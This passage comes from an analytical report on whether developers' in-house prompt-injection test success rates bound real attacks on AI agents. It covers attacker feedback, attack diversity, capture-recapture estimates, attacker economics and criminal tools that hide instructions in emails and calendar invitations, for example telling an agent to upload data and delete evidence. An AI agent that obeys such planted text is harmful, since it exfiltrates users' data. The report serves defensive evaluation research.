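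Knowing the user's request did not help the attacker either. The search attacker succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on Qwen3-4B when it tailored each text to a known request, and in 45.2% when it wrote one general text for many possible requests. Against GPT-5 the rates were 4.5% and 4.7%, and the general texts succeeded in about twice as many scenarios over four runs. One likely reason is that writing for many requests pushed the attacker towards tricks that work widely. However, the general texts never succeeded against GPT-5 on travel bookings, a kind of task missing from the attacker's practice set.

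Other experiments held the target fixed and found that information did help the attacker. Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker that could plant up to three injections during one task and see what the agent did after each. *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, with a second model that compares failed attempts and gives credit for near misses. *IterInject* (2026) starts from proven attack templates and revises them based on the agent's response. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) compares unchanged injections with ones the attacker could revise over up to 64 attempts.

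| Experiment and target | What the attacker gained | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | Feedback during the task | 29.57% | 38.75% |
| *Learning to Inject*, GPT-4.1-nano | Credit for near misses | 95.14% | 97.69% |
| *Learning to Inject*, GPT-5-nano | Credit for near misses | 25.00% | 36.57% |
| *IterInject*, Qwen3.5-27B | Revision of a good template | 24.2% | 66.7% |
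| *BrowseSafe++*, Claude Sonnet 5 | Revision and more attempts | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-5.5 | Revision and more attempts | 0.49% | 65.23% |

The largest gains mix information with extra attempts, so they overstate the value of information alone. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of injections fixed. Removing feedback lowered the attacker's success rate, but feedback from unrelated tasks brought it back up to 35.97%, recovering about 70% of the loss. Feedback about the actual target therefore added only about three percentage points. The rest of the drop may have occurred because the attacker had trained with feedback in its input and performed badly without any.

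The results for the two targets in *Learning to Inject* suggest that detailed feedback matters more against a robust agent. An attacker can learn from its successes against a weak agent, but successes against a robust one are too rare, so it needs feedback showing which failed attempts came close. This supports treating the in-house rate as an upper limit, because lacking that feedback would hinder outsiders most against the agents with low published rates.

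Knowing the defence can also help an attacker. It raised the search attack's success against MELON from 76% to 95%, and in *SecInfer* (2025) an attacker that knew the defence's secret prompts did more damage to the user's own task. OpenAI counts access to the target's hidden reasoning as a major advantage for its own attacker, but hiding the reasoning may protect less than keeping the defence secret. *AutoRAN* (2025), a study of jailbreaks, found that hiding the target's reasoning lowered success by only a few points, although its targets were so weak that the attacker hardly needed to see the reasoning.

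The chance to test an attack and revise it seems to be the most important advantage. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-5.5 attack the older GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.5 succeeded considerably more often when it could test drafts on the target than when it had to write a single attack without testing. Outsiders can get much of this advantage by paying for a subscription.

### How close the search comes to the best attack

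Nobody can measure ε, the gap between a test's success rate and the best possible result, but a stronger attacker with the same access gives a lower bound. In Anthropic's first graphical-interface test of Claude Opus 4.5, the attacker had a success rate of zero. A stronger version of the same attacker later succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios, so ε in the first test was at least 78.6 percentage points.

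Hofer and colleagues ran a similar comparison, changing only the model that wrote the attacks. When GPT-5 wrote them instead of GPT-5-mini, the success rate of the general texts rose from 10.7% to 45.2% against Qwen3-4B and from 0.4% to 4.7% against GPT-5. The 0.4% was therefore not an upper limit, since changing the attack-writing model made the rate more than ten times as high.

In both cases the developer or research team itself found the better attacker, and a search may sometimes come close to the best attack. It would be evidence of this if the success rate stopped rising even when the attacker got more computing power, a better model and a fresh training run, and if independent experts with the same access found nothing more. A success rate that levels off with more attempts is weaker evidence, because this also happens when the attacker can no longer produce new kinds of attack.

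### When the rate is a limit

An in-house rate is an upper limit for the tested scenarios if the test covers every place where an outsider could plant text, runs on the live product or a faithful copy, and gives the attacker at least as much knowledge and practice as outsiders can get. This also requires good evidence that a stronger search for attacks would raise the rate only slightly. The rate is still an upper limit if the test leaves the safeguards off, provided that they would only block attacks.

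If the in-house attacks work on the live product with its safeguards on, and use only details an outsider could learn or guess, their success rate is a lower limit on what outsiders could achieve. An injection works equally well whoever wrote it. The developer may have needed private access to find the text, but an outsider who finds the same text needs only a way to deliver it.

Most published rates, including GPT-Red's rate of below 4% against GPT-5.6, meet neither set of conditions. OpenAI switched off the safeguards and let GPT-Red practise on the target, which biases the rate upwards. But GPT-Red could plant text in only one place, in a copy of a contest's scenarios, and a stronger attacker might have found more successful attacks. These limits bias the rate downwards, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

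Even when the upper-limit argument fails, an in-house rate can exceed the field success rate, because the field success rate averages over all attackers and most of the injections found on the web so far are crude. The argument matters for the few outsiders who would buy a subscription, practise for months and look for a feature the test left out. No published in-house rate has yet met the conditions for an upper limit on these attackers' success rate.

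## Diversity: how many kinds of attack a test covers

A developer that collects thousands of successful injections may have found thousands of weaknesses in its agent, or only three or four. Two injections are of the same kind if they draw the agent away from the user's request in the same way, even if they share few words. In one kind, the attacker tells the agent that the user's task is already finished, so the attacker's task looks like the next one. An automated attacker can rewrite that trick for a thousand emails with different names and amounts, and every version that works counts as another success. Injections on the public web are also repetitive, and most of them come from 54 templates.

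An attack success rate does not depend on how many kinds of attack produced it. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a test of two search strategies. A search that kept refining whatever had already worked had a success rate of 45.5%, against 40.0% for one that kept trying new things. But the refining search found only 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the other found 81, counting each combination of method, setting and harmful result once.

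### Why a trained attacker repeats itself

Suppose an attacker knows two tricks, one that works 60% of the time and one that works 40% of the time, and earns one point for each success. If it uses the better trick in a share *q* of its attempts, its average reward is

0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*.

The reward is highest when *q* is 1, so training pushes the attacker to drop the second trick, even though it works on the agent 40% of the time. If both tricks worked equally well, every mixture would get the same reward, so training would still not favor keeping both. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse.

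Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this loss in jailbreaks, after Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported it in theirs. Tava trained an attacker and a defender together in three separate runs and rewarded the attacker only for success. At each checkpoint the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. An embedding model then turned each attack into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lay close together, and Tava compared the average distance between attacks on the same request before and after training:

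diversity retained = average distance after training ÷ average distance before training.

After 24 rounds of attacker training, the three runs retained 63%, 61% and 63% of their original diversity, while the attacker's success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, diversity first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level before falling, so a developer who checked only early in training would have seen no problem. Tava decided when to stop after seeing intermediate results, which makes the exact figures less certain, and attackers that write injections may lose diversity faster or more slowly.

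### Counting kinds instead of wordings

Developers can reward an attacker for variety, but this works only if the reward measures whether the attacks use different tricks. Common measures are based on how many word sequences two attacks share, how far apart their embeddings are, or how unpredictable the attacker's word choice is. An attacker can score well on all of these without using a new trick. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites RL-Hammer, an attacker trained with a reward for variety. Its developers found that it earned the reward by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text while repeating the same trick.

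Damianakis and Psounis instead count kinds of attack using a fixed list of 34 techniques in six classes, with 132 finer variants. A technique counts as covered if at least one injection that uses it succeeds. On AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target, they compared their own attacker, AutoPI, with others built to succeed as often as possible. One of these, the trained attacker CtH, succeeded in 87.4% of scenarios but covered only 21 techniques, and more than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. AutoPI, which tries every entry on the list in turn, succeeded in 42.9% of scenarios and covered 31 techniques.

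AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it writes its attacks from the same list the researchers use for scoring. It also stops at its first success in each scenario, so the total depends on how many scenarios it breaks. When Damianakis and Psounis compared equal numbers of successes from each attacker, AutoPI's lead over its closest rival shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. On embedding distance, which does not use the list, that rival did as well or better across all scenarios. Running AutoPI in two ways with the same 529 attempts per scenario gives stronger evidence. It broke 67.0% of scenarios with 20 techniques when it only refined a good starting text, and 42.9% with 31 techniques when it worked through the list.

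He and colleagues have the attacker's own successes supply the list. Their procedure works as follows:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and explains how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. A program turns the explanations into embeddings and looks for 32 basic tricks that can be combined to reproduce them.
3. When a new injection succeeds, another language model judges how fully the known tricks explain it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Call this score *E*.
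4. The attacker receives a bonus in proportion to 1 − *E* if the injection succeeded, and no bonus if it failed. A reworded old trick therefore earns almost nothing.
5. After every 25 training steps, the program rebuilds the list to include the new tricks, so that repeating them stops paying as well.

Step 2 is a standard method called sparse dictionary learning. If the columns of *X* are the explanations, the columns of *D* are the basic tricks and *Γ* holds the weights that combine them, the program minimises

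½‖*X* − *DΓ*‖² + α‖*Γ*‖₁.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction of the explanations. The second penalises large weights, which leaves most of them at zero, so each explanation uses only a few tricks.

AI companies also try to prevent collapse. Wallace and colleagues want GPT-Red to produce several types of attack even for the same goal and setting. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google DeepMind rewards its attacker for new ways of manipulating the agent rather than new wordings, but has not published its list of strategies or the number covered. A buyer who sees a low attack success rate therefore can't tell how many kinds of attack the agent resisted.

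### A larger collection and a weaker agent

In He and colleagues' PIPETTE paper, agents retrained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests than agents trained on a smaller collection. This does not mean that agents trained on the larger collection were easier to hijack than untrained agents. Zorz (2026) reported the result on 20 November 2026 in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

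He et al. ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 scenarios and kept every injection that worked. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of the scenarios and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the model on each attacker's collection, and did the same with a small Llama model. They used two training methods: imitation, in which the model copies recorded correct behaviour, and reinforcement learning.

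The researchers tested each trained agent on 40 different scenarios with three attacks it had not trained on. One was a fixed set, and the other two were searches with about 250 attempts per scenario. The table gives the number of scenarios broken by whichever of the three attacks did best, and includes agents trained on the attacks that PIPETTE's own attacker found:

| Scenarios broken, out of 40 | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
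|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collections gave worse protection than RL-Hammer's in three of the four rows, but the difference is large only in the first row. The others differ by one or two scenarios, which could easily be chance. PIPETTE's attacks gave more consistent results, with the fewest broken scenarios in every row. Its collections were also the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen, so a large collection does no harm in itself.

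Lack of variety could plausibly explain PISmith's results. The researchers used the same score from 0 to 1 to measure how well the tricks in each collection explained a set of unseen attacks. For Qwen, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. But a language model assigns these scores, and nobody has checked it against human judges. The collections also differed in size and in how the attackers sampled scenarios. The researchers do not claim that variety explains the whole gap.

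The 40 scenarios were chosen to be hard to defend. Simple attacks had already succeeded in all of them against an untrained Qwen3-4B, so the success rates are higher than they would be on a random selection. The table also makes imitation look better than it was. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, the Llama model completed only 15.46% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.21%, and an agent that gives up early has fewer chances to do what an attacker asks.

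An earlier paper from the same team comes closer to showing that extra attacks can do harm. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that an attacker may generate many new texts without producing any new kinds of attack. Damianakis and Psounis report that when the team added generated attacks that clustered on two templates to an agent's training, the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

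### Repairing the favourite trick

A collapsed attacker also exaggerates the effect of repairs, even if it occasionally uses other tricks. Suppose an agent has ten weaknesses, and an attack on any of them succeeds 20% of the time. If the in-house attacker targets one weakness in 91% of its attempts and each of the other nine in 1%, repairing the first weakness cuts the attacker's success rate from 20% to 1.8%. For an outsider who chooses among the ten at random, the rate falls only to 18%. Retraining the attacker might reveal only one more weakness each time.

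The research that compared the two search strategies also found a milder version of this problem in existing defences. PIGuard lowered the attack success rate more than MELON or Spotlighting did, but it removed 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, while MELON removed 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked at least once.

An attacker that can use many techniques may also underuse an effective one. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which an adaptive attacker broke 40% of scenarios on Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 attempts. When the researchers restricted the attacker to one technique, text that imitates a new turn in the conversation, it broke 64%. The unrestricted attacker could also have used that technique, so its 40% reflected a poor choice of attacks as well as the agent's resistance.

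### Estimating what two searches both missed

The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how many kinds of attack remain undiscovered. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked. If a third is marked, the first catch probably contained about a third of the fish in the lake.

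For attacks, let *n*₁ be the number of kinds that the in-house search found, *n*₂ the number that outsiders found, and *m* the number that both found. The estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*.

Suppose the in-house search finds 40 kinds of attack and outsiders find 30, with 10 in common, for a combined 40 + 30 − 10 = 60 kinds. The in-house search found 10 of the outsiders' 30, or a third, so its 40 kinds are probably about a third of the total. The estimated total is therefore 40 × 30 ÷ 10 = 120, which leaves 60 kinds that neither search found. With an overlap of only 10, chance alone makes this estimate imprecise, and the usual approximate 95% range is about 70 to 160.

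The method assumes that the agent stays the same, and developers break this assumption whenever they fix what they find. If the developer blocks most of the 40 kinds of attack it found before outsiders start, the overlap might fall from 10 to 2, and the estimate would rise to 600 even though the agent had improved. The developer and the outsiders should attack the same frozen version to avoid this.

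The estimate also assumes that the searches are independent. In-house and outside attackers read the same research and may use similar language models to write their attacks, so they tend to find the same things. Gray Swan's Shade, which draws on attacks people have submitted, would overlap even more with outside attackers. This extra overlap makes the estimate too low.

The estimate also assumes that every kind of attack is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 150 kinds, and each search has an 80% chance of finding each of 30 easy kinds and a 10% chance of finding each of 120 hard kinds. Each search would find about 36 kinds, with about 20 in common, and the estimate would be about 64. It would miss more than half of the kinds because both searches mostly found the easy ones.

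Finally, both teams must sort attacks into kinds in the same way. If one team treats two variants as the same kind and the other counts them separately, the counted overlap will be too low and the estimate will be too high. Measured coverage also depends on how finely attacks are sorted. AutoPI's successes covered 91% of the techniques on its list but only 59% of the finer variants.

The estimate also leaves out any technique missing from the researchers' list, because such a technique could never have been counted. In Damianakis and Psounis's results, AutoPI succeeded with 31 techniques and three rival attackers together succeeded with 28, including 25 that also worked for AutoPI. The formula gives 31 × 28 ÷ 25, or about 35, which is close to the 34 techniques on the list, all of which worked for at least one attacker. This close match doesn't show that the search was complete, since it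 covers only listed techniques.

A forecast also depends less on how many kinds of attack a test missed than on how often attackers will use them. Kinds that two serious searches missed are probably hard to find, so most outsiders may never try them. But once someone publishes one, anyone can easily use it.

### Password guessing as a precedent

Security researchers faced a similar problem with passwords. They had long measured a password's strength by how many guesses an automated tool needed to find it, assuming the tool behaved roughly like a real attacker. Ur, Segreti and colleagues (2015) tested that assumption in *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability*. They ran four automated approaches on several sets of passwords and hired KoreLogic, a password-recovery company, to attack three of the sets.

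Single tools did badly with their default settings. On passwords of at least eight characters that had to mix letters, digits and symbols, the popular tool Hashcat guessed about 2% with its default rules and 30% with better ones. John the Ripper, another tool, improved from under 3% to 29%. The professionals guessed 44% of these passwords within 100 trillion guesses. A researcher who relied on either tool's default settings would have underestimated the professionals' success by a factor of about 15 or more.

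The four approaches together came much closer to the professionals' results. Ur and colleagues counted a password as guessed if any of the four well-configured approaches found it, and the combination guessed more than 40% of the same set within 10 trillion guesses per approach. Up to about that point, the professionals never did much better than the combination on any of the three sets and often did worse. Then an analyst studied the passwords already cracked and wrote new rules, and the professionals' success rose sharply.

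The combination worked because the approaches found different passwords. In each of the three harder sets, 28% of the passwords guessed by any of the three approaches compared were guessed by only one of them. Results for a single password could differ greatly. John the Ripper found "P@ssw0rd!" on its 801st guess, while an approach that had learned common password structures never found it. The choice of approach mattered much less for comparisons of whole sets, such as whether longer passwords are safer.

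Agent developers could copy this method by running several attackers with different designs, tuning each one carefully, and counting a scenario as broken if any of them breaks it. Results from Damianakis and Psounis suggest that this would reveal more broken scenarios than a single attacker would. On a set of 41 contest scenarios, two attackers that had trained beforehand broke 16 and 15. AutoPI broke 14, including two that neither of the others broke. The password study also suggests that a single attacker may be more useful for comparing agents than for deciding whether a particular deployment is safe.

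The close match between password-guessing tools and professionals is less likely to carry over to attacks on agents. A password does not change while someone guesses it, and a guess is either right or wrong. The tools could also learn what people really choose from millions of leaked passwords, but developers have no comparable record of successful attacks on agents. KoreLogic's analysts used Hashcat and John the Ripper with their own word lists and rules, so it is not surprising that well-configured versions of the same tools got similar results. But people who attack agents can invent a new trick, plant text somewhere the test left out or exploit a software bug.

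Even for passwords, the best combination soon changed. A year later, *Fast, Lean, and Accurate* (2016) reported that neural networks often guessed passwords better than existing methods. For agents, the contest in which the search attack broke 69% of scenarios and people broke all of them included only one automated method, so it doesn't show how close several different methods would have come to matching people.

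## Incentives: what attackers want and what an attack costs

An attack method that a developer's tests missed does no harm until somebody uses it, and people use the methods that get them what they want. In-house attackers, criminals, contestants and researchers all try to hijack agents, but for different rewards, so they choose different targets and methods.

An in-house attacker earns its reward when a judge records a success. The developer has already chosen the goal, so nothing steers the attacker toward goals that would make money. Its attacks also carry no risk of arrest, and the developer pays for the computing power.

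Criminals want money, or data worth money, and weigh it against the cost and risk of the attack. This favours cheap methods that work on many victims or on a few rich ones, and it favours secrecy. *Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, Baines and Black, 2026), written for the security company VulnCheck, covers attacks on ordinary software. A third of the 2025 flaws it linked to ransomware gangs still had no public or commercial attack code in January 2026, which suggests that the gangs kept their methods secret.

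Researchers want findings they can publish, so they prefer well-known products and new methods. Constantin reported that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The flaws researchers find are real, but criminals may have no use for them. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning. In some of them, academics had attacked systems in live use, but it was unclear who else would want to.

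Condon and colleagues' data show how much these aims can differ. Of the ten software flaws from 2025 with the most public attack code, eight were in open-source projects, which researchers can easily obtain and study. State-backed groups relied more on flaws in devices at the edge of a company's network, which gave them a way into the network. Ransomware gangs made more use of flaws in file-transfer and virtualisation software, which gave them direct access to data they could steal or encrypt.

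Contestants want prizes, so the scoring rules shape their methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their own expertise. A criminal who could make queries cheaply might well have preferred the third-placed team's approach, because human time also costs money.

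### When an attack pays

A campaign makes a profit when

*N* × *s* × *v* > *C*,

where *N* is the number of agents that meet the attack, *s* is the share of those attacks that succeed, *v* is the attacker's average gain from a success, and *C* is the total cost, including labour, tools and the expected cost of getting caught. Three invented campaigns show how little the success rate determines by itself:

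| Campaign | Agents reached | Success rate | Gain per success | Income | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass email | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | $20 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Attack on a little-used agent | 200 | 30% | $10 | $600 | $5,000 | −$4,400 |
| Attack on one company's payments agent | 1 | 5% | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |

The last row gives an average. The attacker loses $10,000 nineteen times out of twenty.

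By the same condition, a campaign breaks even at a success rate of *C* ÷ (*N* × *v*), which is 0.025% for the mass email. If the developer cuts the success rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, thefts halve but the campaign still makes money. If the developer cuts it below 0.025%, the campaign loses money and a rational criminal stops sending the emails, so exposure falls as well. For the little-used agent, the break-even rate is 250%, so the attack would lose money even if it always worked.

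The gain in this calculation is what the attacker gets, which can differ from what the victim loses. An injection that deletes a user's files may do great damage but earn a thief nothing, though an in-house test would count it as a full success. The gain also depends on what the agent can do. Forcepoint, quoted by Help Net Security, rates a browser assistant as low-risk if it can only summarise, but considers an agent that can send email, run commands or make payments a high-impact target.

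Criminals also compare an attack with their other options. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 study of criminal forums by an email security company, speculates that criminals have not moved to attacking AI systems on a large scale because tricking people still works so well. If ordinary phishing would earn $30,000 from the same million addresses, the mass campaign in the table is a poor use of a criminal's time even though it is profitable. The success of phishing protects agents only to a point, because a criminal who is already sending a phishing email can add hidden text for an agent at almost no extra cost.

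### Why exposure can rise while the success rate stays the same

Suppose attacks on an agent succeed 1% of the time, a campaign reaches 10,000 users, and each success earns the attacker $5. The campaign brings in $500, so nobody would spend $1,000 on it. If the developer then lets the agent make payments, and each success earns $50 as a result, the same campaign brings in $5,000. Without the new feature, the campaign would also have become profitable if its cost had fallen to $300. In both cases more users are exposed to attacks and lose money, but the success rate in the developer's test is still 1%.

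Google thinks the injections it found on the web were crude because criminals used to regard indirect injection as exotic and difficult, and because a hijacked AI system often could not carry out a harmful action reliably. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. More capable agents are worth more to an attacker, and criminals have begun to automate their work with their own agents, which lowers the cost of an attack. The 32% rise in malicious injections over three months is only weak support for this forecast.

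*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on research by the security company Bitsight into an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums. The tool runs on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use a paid AI model, so others pay for its queries. It scans for ways into computer systems and is not an injection tool. Stolen keys would also cut the cost of writing and testing injections, however, and an attacker who pays nothing for queries has much less reason to stop after ten attempts.

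Researchers testing machine learning systems have long left out such costs. In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) object that researchers compare defences as if attacks cost nothing and as if either every input or no input were an attack. They instead model a game in which attacker and defender both weigh costs and gains, and the defender's costs include any accuracy the defence loses on harmless inputs. Agent tests make the same simplification when every scenario contains an attack.

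### Tools for sale

The August 2026 reports that criminals were turning to prompt injection come from Proofpoint's research. The company found sellers offering programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month.

The methods are simple. One tool writes an email with white text on a white background, which a person would not notice but an agent may read. Another hides an instruction to send out spreadsheets in an ordinary-looking confidentiality agreement, though Proofpoint doubts that an agent would always process it, because of its position in the file. The calendar tool disguises its instructions as a meeting agenda. The invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it, and the agent may read the instructions when it summarises the day. In Proofpoint's example,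 the instructions are to upload data and then delete the evidence. Sellers also plan to hide instructions in advertisements, for instance in an image's text description.

If each successful attack earned $50 (an invented figure), the buyer would need only three a month to cover the $150 subscription. At a success rate of 0.1%, that would mean reaching about 3,000 agents. The true cost is higher because the buyer must also send the messages and turn stolen data into money.

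An advertisement is not evidence that a tool works or that anyone has bought it, and sellers collect subscriptions whether or not the attacks succeed. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) quotes Proofpoint researcher Yaniv Miron as saying that most reporting so far had come from research and speculation rather than from attacks in the wild. In November, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that Proofpoint had not established widespread exploitation. Proofpoint's caution is fairly convincing because the company sells protection against such attacks and so had an incentive to exaggerate the threat.

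These tools could change how often agents are attacked more than how often attacks succeed. Hidden text is an old trick that developers already test for, and it probably fails against the best agents nearly every time. But criminals no longer need to understand agents to try it, and the messages would arrive by email and calendar, so searches of the public web cannot find them.

### Do real attackers use sophisticated methods?

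Apruzzese and colleagues wrote their paper because of a similar gap in an earlier field. Researchers had published many gradient-based attacks, which make tiny changes to an image or file so that a model misclassifies it, but people in industry replied that real attackers just guess. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved computing gradients.

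The researchers then obtained data from a security company that used deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. When the researchers closely examined a small part of the rest, they found evasion techniques that were decades old and still worked.

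The evidence is limited because the sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. If somebody had computed a perfect evasion, the detector would have passed the page with high confidence and the experts would never have seen it. The researchers admit that they can't prove what real attackers do. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites them to support the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection.

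Their explanation is that an attacker with enough resources will always succeed eventually, but a real attacker takes the cheapest route to the objective. Researchers had mostly ignored these costs. Of 88 papers on attacking machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labour.

The explanation probably applies to agents better than the observation does. A gradient attack required a specialist in 2022, but an attacker can now rent a language model to write and revise injections, so a fairly sophisticated attack no longer takes much expertise. Attackers will keep using crude tricks while these are cheap and work often enough. As agents become more resistant to them, some criminals will go back to tricking people and others will pay for better injections, whichever earns them more.

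### The precedent of software flaws

Software security has years of records on how serious flaws are and which ones attackers use. A public catalogue called CVE gives each known flaw a number. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how easy the flaw is to exploit and how much damage an exploit would do. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days.

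Attackers use only a small share of the flaws available to them. Of the roughly 40,000 flaws numbered for 2025, 26% had attack code or details available by the end of that year, and attackers had used 1%, according to Condon and colleagues. Empirical Security (2026), the company behind EPSS, estimates that attackers eventually exploit about 2.5% of published flaws. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* puts the share at about 6%. The estimates differ partly because Condon and colleagues followed new flaws for at most a year, and probably also because the companies accept different evidence of exploitation.

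Severity turns out to be a poor guide to which flaws these are. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* (2025) compared two strategies for choosing what to repair, and checked them against the flaws that attackers exploited over the following 30 days:

| Strategy | Share of all flaws repaired | Share of exploited flaws repaired | Share of repairs that were of exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
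| Repair everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| Repair the flaws with the highest EPSS scores | 6% | About the same | 47% |

Picking half of all flaws at random would catch about half of the exploited ones. The CVSS strategy therefore does about 1.5 times as well as chance (74.6 ÷ 50.7), and the EPSS strategy about 12 times as well (74.6 ÷ 6). Roytman and Jacobs (2019), in *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System*, had already found that only 5% to 7% of flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more were exploited.

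EPSS's own makers ran the 2025 comparison, and a report announced through Business Wire was less favorable. It compared about 4,920 exploited flaws with common warning signs, including CVSS and EPSS scores, and concluded that these signs predict exploitation poorly. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives the 2026 version a score of 0.633, on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.025 and perfect forecasts get 1. This suggests that attackers' choices can be forecast much better than chance, but far from perfectly.

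An in-house attack success rate resembles the part of a CVSS score that measures ease of exploitation. It can show that an attack would be easy, but not that anyone will try it. Software security needed years of outcome data to move from measuring ease to estimating likelihood. EPSS is now trained on about 12,000 flaws that attackers exploit each month, and nobody has a comparable record for agents.

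A sudden increase in known weaknesses may not bring an equal increase in attacks either. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), another VulnCheck study, found that the number of published flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, while the number newly known to be exploited rose by only 10%. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI (1.3%), about the same rate as for other flaws. An in-house attacker that finds ten times as many injections may therefore have little effect on what criminals do, at least at first.

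But attacks can come years after a flaw is found. Cyentia found that 38% of current exploitation attempts target flaws more than ten years old, because many organisations never install the patch. A company that hosts its own agent can update it for every user at once, which should reduce how long an injection keeps working. Agents that businesses build on downloadable models may stay vulnerable much longer.

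### What developers choose to report

Developers also have an incentive to report low attack success rates, because a low rate helps to sell an agent and a high one attracts news coverage. They can get a low rate without falsifying anything, because they choose the attacker, the scenarios, the number of attempts and the settings. Anthropic's eight success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 in the browser ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and a company that published only the lowest would still be reporting a true result.

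When a developer stops testing matters as much as which figure it reports. Anthropic's first graphical-interface test gave an attack success rate of zero for Claude Opus 4.5, which left the company little commercial reason to test with a stronger attacker. It did so anyway and published the much worse result, so developers do not always follow this incentive. A developer can also bias the rate more subtly by checking the grading of surprising attack successes more carefully than that of surprising failures. Even if each correction is right, this uneven checking lowers the reported rate.

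Developers also have reasons to want a strong attacker. They need one to find weaknesses before criminals do, and their researchers gain credit for building it. A paper that introduces both an attacker and an agent trained against it looks best if the attacker defeats older agents but fails against the new one. Real progress would produce the same pattern, so readers cannot tell from the result alone whether it reflects progress or the incentive to look good.

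Academic researchers who invent attacks have the opposite incentive, to report high success rates. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) argue in *AttackBench* that each new gradient-based attack seems to outperform earlier ones because its inventors choose their own set-up, settings and number of queries. They propose testing every attack under the same conditions. A common test for agents, with a fixed attacker and budget, would also remove some of developers' freedom to choose test conditions, although developers could then train their agents to pass it.

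Outside testing helps most when the tester chooses the method and can publish results that embarrass the developer. Current arrangements only partly meet these conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Gray Swan, but they publish the results in their own system cards, and Gray Swan earns money from the companies whose agents it tests.

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires developers to publish how often prompt injections succeed against their agents. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to describe the role of outside evaluators. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single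 incident. That definition excludes the ordinary theft of a user's documents.

Voluntary disclosure can also stall. Anthropic announced in 2026 that Claude had identified 23,019 potential flaws in other people's software, and opened a public ledger to track them. According to Garrity, the ledger had not grown since its launch, more than 150 findings had passed Anthropic's deadline for disclosure, and only 126 findings had led to published flaws. Some delay is reasonable while software makers prepare fixes. Garrity's company sells competing information about flaws, but anyone can check the number of published flaws.

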